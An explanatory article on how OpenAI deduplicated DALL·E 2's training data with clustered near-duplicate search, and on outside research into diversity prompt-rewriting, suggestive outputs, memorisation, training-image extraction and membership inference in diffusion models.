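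OpenAI did not publish a comparison of DALL·E 3 under strict and loose filters. In an early trial of the model, the people in the pictures tended to be white, young and female, whereas the DALL·E 2 audits had found a skew toward men. This apparent reversal may be due to the requests, which came from real users who may have asked for women more often. OpenAI said that the biases in the trial resembled those of DALL·E 2, which is hard to reconcile with the audits.

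Early versions also sometimes produced suggestive pictures for harmless prompts, especially pictures of women. One such prompt described two men chasing a woman as she ran away. Looser filters may have contributed, since they let more sexualised images into the training data. After training, OpenAI had the system regenerate any picture that a classifier flagged, this time steering away from suggestive content. On prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the rate of suggestive pictures fell to 0.7%.

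For DALL·E 3, OpenAI also addressed diversity outside the training data. ChatGPT rewrote vague requests before they reached the image model, and OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that the rewrites described a wider range of people. This raised the score on OpenAI's internal test of the rewrites from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second language model to revise the prompts raised it to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched without this step because of the trade-offs with speed and user experience. Early versions of the rewriting sometimes added people to scenes where the user had not asked for any.

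## Removing near-duplicates to stop the model copying its training images

OpenAI made its third change to the data to prevent regurgitation, in which a model outputs a near-exact copy of a training image. Internal predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes did this. OpenAI wanted the model to create original pictures and noted that copies could raise legal questions about copyright, ownership and the privacy of people in photographs.

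To study the problem, OpenAI used a trained model to generate a picture for each of 50,000 captions from the training data. It ranked the pictures by their similarity to the caption's original training image, and staff checked the closest matches by eye. They found a few hundred copies, less than 1% of the pictures.

Almost all the copied images were simple vector graphics, which contain little information and are probably easy to memorise. Every copied image also had near-duplicates in the training data. For example, the data might contain drawings of the same clock showing one o'clock, two o'clock, three o'clock and so on.

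Duplicates can cause copying because the network learns to predict an average of the images that fit a caption, and many near-identical images pull that average towards a copy. Still, most duplicated images did not cause copying. Fewer than 1% of the captions had produced a copy, although OpenAI later removed almost a quarter of its data as surplus near-duplicates.

OpenAI had already looked for copies in 2021, when Nichol and colleagues used GLIDE (filtered) to generate images for 30,000 training captions. They measured the distance between each image and its original in CLIP's embedding space, inspected the closest pairs, and found no faithful copies. But GLIDE (filtered) was a small model, and larger models tend to memorise more, so this was weak evidence that DALL·E 2 would not copy its training images.

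### Finding duplicates without comparing every pair

OpenAI planned to use a neural network to find groups of similar images and keep one from each group. This meant comparing every image with every other. A dataset of n images contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 600 million images, for example, would need about 180 quadrillion comparisons. OpenAI put its own figure at "hundreds of quadrillions". It thought that many comparisons were feasible, but it found a method that needed far less computation and worked almost as well.

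The faster method first sorts the images into clusters. K-means, a common way to do this, chooses a number of central points among the embeddings and assigns each image to the nearest one. Similar images usually end up in the same cluster, so the program compares images only within clusters. With K clusters of equal size, each contains n/K images and about (n/K)²/2 pairs. The total across all clusters is about n²/(2K) pairs, or 1/K of the original number. With 1,024 clusters, the 180 quadrillion comparisons in the example fall to about 176 trillion.

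Real clusters differ in size, which reduces the saving because the work for each cluster grows with the square of its size. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) used the same approach on 440 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. One of its 50,000 clusters contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. Even so, the paper estimated that clustering cut the work from about 190 quadrillion comparisons to about 5 trillion.

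The method misses duplicates that fall on opposite sides of a boundary between clusters. When OpenAI tested it on a small part of its data with 1,024 clusters, it found 85% of the duplicate pairs. OpenAI then repeated the clustering on different random subsets of the data, which moved the boundaries, so a pair separated in one clustering could share a cluster in another. Searching across five clusterings found 97% of the pairs. This took five times as much work as searching one clustering, but still about 200 times less than comparing every pair.

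The five clusterings tended to miss the same pairs, probably because some pairs are only just similar enough to count as duplicates and often end up in different clusters. If the misses had been independent, the chance of all five missing a pair would have been 0.15⁵, or about 0.008%, so they would have found over 99.9% of pairs. Two clusterings would already have found almost 98%. If instead three quarters of pairs always shared a cluster and the rest did so 40% of the time, one clustering would find 85% of pairs and five would find 98%, close to OpenAI's result.

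Although the program misses 3% of pairs, it still removes most copies of the most heavily duplicated images, which carry the greatest risk of copying. If a boundary splits 100 copies of a logo between two clusters, the program keeps one copy from each, so two remain.

### The effect on picture quality

Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset, about five times as much as the filters for violence and sex did. Many of the near-duplicate pairs it found differed in meaningful ways. For example, pictures of one clock at different times may lead a model to memorise that clock, but they may also help it learn how clocks show the time. OpenAI worried that removing so many images like these had made the model worse.

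OpenAI was concerned that deduplication would reduce image quality, so it trained two models with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the deduplicated version. Human raters slightly preferred the second, though OpenAI did not report by how much. It used the same evaluation as for GLIDE, in which raters saw two pictures and chose the more realistic one or the one that better matched a caption. For GLIDE, Nichol and colleagues usually collected 1,000 comparisons for each question, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With a sample of that size, a slight preference could be chance, but the result is still good evidence against a large loss of quality.

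Abbas and colleagues found something similar when they trained CLIP models on deduplicated data. Removing 37% of the images did not reduce accuracy on a standard object-recognition test, and removing 50% reduced it by less than half a percentage point while halving the training time. CLIP recognises images rather than generating them, so this result supports only the general idea that models learn little from near-duplicates.

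Later developers have removed similar shares of their data, partly to reduce memorisation. The technical report on the image generator *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes searching for duplicates within 16,000 clusters and removing about 20% of the images. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes using 10,000 clusters to remove about 30% of the training data for its video models, keeping the highest-resolution version of each duplicated video.

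### What zero copies in 50,000 pictures means

OpenAI repeated its 50,000-caption test on the model trained on deduplicated data and found no copies. It then compared each generated image with the whole training set, in case the model had copied an image that belonged to a different caption, and again found no copies.

The true copying rate could be above zero even though no copies were found in 50,000 pictures. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no copies is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.006%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the rate for captions of this kind was below 6 in 100,000. If "a few hundred" means about 300, the rate before deduplication was 0.6%, and deduplication reduced it roughly a hundredfold or more.

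This calculation assumes that the search would detect any copy. If OpenAI used similar measures to remove duplicates and to look for copies, both steps could miss the same kinds of image.

OpenAI also generated only one image per caption in this test. If a model copies a training image once in every 500 attempts, a single attempt has a 0.2% chance of revealing it. Someone trying to extract training images would choose the captions most likely to produce copies and try each one many times. OpenAI reported no test of this kind.

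### Deliberate extraction from other models

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports such a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers took the captions of its 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures for each, or 175 million in total. Different random noise normally leads to different pictures, so they looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 pictures were nearly identical. They compared these pictures with the training images. By a strict measure of pixel distance, 94 were copies, and a check by eye brought the total to 109.

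That is only about one caption in 3,200, even though the researchers had chosen captions that were likely to produce copies. In 58% of the copies, the main subject was a recognisable person, and many others showed products for sale, whereas the copies in OpenAI's test were mostly simple graphics. Copying can therefore affect people's privacy as well as the owners of logos and icons.

Imagen, a larger model from Google, copied more often. Nasr and colleagues prompted it with the captions of 1,000 highly duplicated images and extracted 23 of the images. They also tried the 500 images least like the rest of the training data, and Imagen reproduced three, although each occurred only once. They extracted nothing from Stable Diffusion this way, even with 10,000 unusual images.

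The three unusual images matter most for judging OpenAI's method, because deduplication can't stop a model copying an image that has no duplicates. Nasr and colleagues attributed the difference between the models to Imagen's greater size, longer training and smaller dataset. Imagen has 2 billion parameters and DALL·E 2's decoder has 3.5 billion, so DALL·E 2 may also have been able to memorise some unique images. OpenAI's test would probably have missed a few such cases among hundreds of millions of images.

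### How much deduplication helped elsewhere

Nasr and colleagues also tested deduplication on CIFAR-10, a research collection of 50,000 small photographs. They removed 5,275 near-duplicates, retrained their model and counted the copies of training images in about a million generated pictures. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) compared Stable Diffusion 1 with version 2, which was trained on data its developer had deduplicated.

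| Models | What the researchers counted | Without deduplication | With deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test models | Copies from 50,000 captions | A few hundred | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 models | Copies in about 1 million pictures | 1,280 | 986 |
| Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 | Exact copies | 71 | 4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 | Copies of templates | 45 | 21 |

The CIFAR-10 result is the weakest, with a drop of only 23%. The dataset is so small that a model sees each photograph many times during training, which can cause memorisation even without duplicates. Nasr and colleagues expected deduplication to work much better on large datasets, where they had seen a stronger link between duplication and copying.

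Webster's count of four exact copies from Stable Diffusion 2 is uncertain, because the paper's text reports none. The copies of templates are more informative. A template is a picture that occurs in many versions differing in only one area, such as a shop's photograph of a room with carpets of different colours. Stable Diffusion 2 still copied some of these. Its developer had found duplicates with a perceptual hash, a short code computed from an image's appearance, and Webster suggested that a looser definition of a duplicate might be needed.

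OpenAI's clock is also a template, since only the hands change. Its method did group such pictures together, which may be one reason the company found no copies afterwards. This suggests that deleting pictures with meaningful differences, which had worried OpenAI, helped make the method effective.

Esser, Kulal and colleagues, who developed Stable Diffusion 3, ran the closest outside test of OpenAI's approach in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024). They followed OpenAI's write-up in choosing the number of clusters and used 16,000. They trained small models with the design of Stable Diffusion 2.1, one on data with only exact duplicates removed and another on data with near-duplicates removed as well. They then repeated Nasr and colleagues' extraction test with 350,000 highly duplicated images. Removing near-duplicates cut the number of suspected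 copies to a fifth.

This comparison is fairer than the one between Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, which differed in more than their data. It probably understates the benefit of deduplication, because even the baseline had no exact duplicates. But some suspected copies remained, so a targeted search might have found copies where OpenAI found none.

### Captions and copying

Duplicates alone can't explain which images a model copies. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023) found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied some heavily duplicated images, but only when the duplicates had similar captions. Webster likewise found that the duplicates of copied images were more likely to share a caption. This may be why so few of the duplicates in OpenAI's data led to copies.

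Somepalli and colleagues tested how captions affect copying by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small sets of images, some of which they repeated. When a repeated image always had the same caption, copying increased with the number of repetitions. When its caption varied, copying was lower and decreased with more repetitions, although picture quality fell somewhat. Copying was lowest when every image had the same caption, "An image". A specific caption seems to make the model retrieve one particular picture, and an image without duplicates can have such a caption too.

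Somepalli and colleagues also gave 100,000 prompts written by real users to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which had been trained on deduplicated data. About 1,200 of its pictures were still similar enough to a training image to be possible copies. Some were false matches between simple textures, but the researchers had searched only about 40% of the training data, so they thought the true number was probably higher. Their standard was looser than OpenAI's, since a copy of one object in a picture could count.

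Their paper wrongly cites OpenAI's write-up as evidence that models trained on deduplicated data still copy images. OpenAI reported no copies from its deduplicated model, though it called deduplication only "a good first step" and said that it leaves open why and how such models memorise images.

### Outside tests of DALL·E 2

No outside researchers appear to have published a test of whether training images can be extracted from DALL·E 2 itself. The closest work is a small membership inference experiment in *Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models* (2024). Membership inference means working out whether a particular image was in the training data, which is easier than getting the model to reproduce it.

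The experiment used DALL·E 2's feature for making variations of an uploaded picture, on the theory that the model would change a picture less if it had been trained on it. The researchers uploaded 30 famous paintings, which they assumed were in the training data, and imitations that Stable Diffusion 3 had made from the paintings' titles. For example, DALL·E 2 kept most of the main features of Monet's *Water Lily Pond* but changed the number of flowers and lily pads in the imitation. Given a painting and an imitation, the method would pick the painting 76% or 88% of the time, depending on how the researchers measured the change.

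Later work casts doubt on this result. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on four versions of Stable Diffusion, using training images and other images chosen to be similar in kind. With equal numbers of each, the method scored between 45% and 51%, about the same as guessing. In the DALL·E 2 experiment, the method may therefore have separated real paintings from AI-generated pictures without detecting anything about the training data.

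Qi and colleagues' method scored about 66% on Stable Diffusion. It did better than an earlier method on DALL·E 3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. These results suggest that models retain faint traces of many training images, but don't show that anyone can recover the images.

### Why a model can still draw protected characters

Deduplication removes copies of the same picture, but a famous cartoon character appears in many different pictures. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 images of a character, and 3,000 of them are surplus copies of a few posters. Deduplication removes those 3,000. The other 7,000 show the character in different poses and places, so the model can still learn its face, colours and costume, and draw it in a new scene without copying any single image.

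A looser definition of a duplicate would not solve this problem. Abbas and colleagues distinguish altered versions of the same picture, such as different crops, from separate pictures of similar things, such as two golden retrievers in two parks. A threshold loose enough to group every picture of a character would probably also group many ordinary pictures of dogs in parks, and removing those would take away the variety the model needs to draw dogs well. To prevent a model from learning a character, developers would have to find and remove pictures of that character, much as OpenAI did with violent and sexual images.

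Tests for copying don't detect this problem either. Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama and got a picture that was clearly of him. They did not count it as memorised, because its distance from the closest training images was at least twice their limit for a copy. A model could likewise pass OpenAI's test and still draw a protected character whenever a user asked for one.
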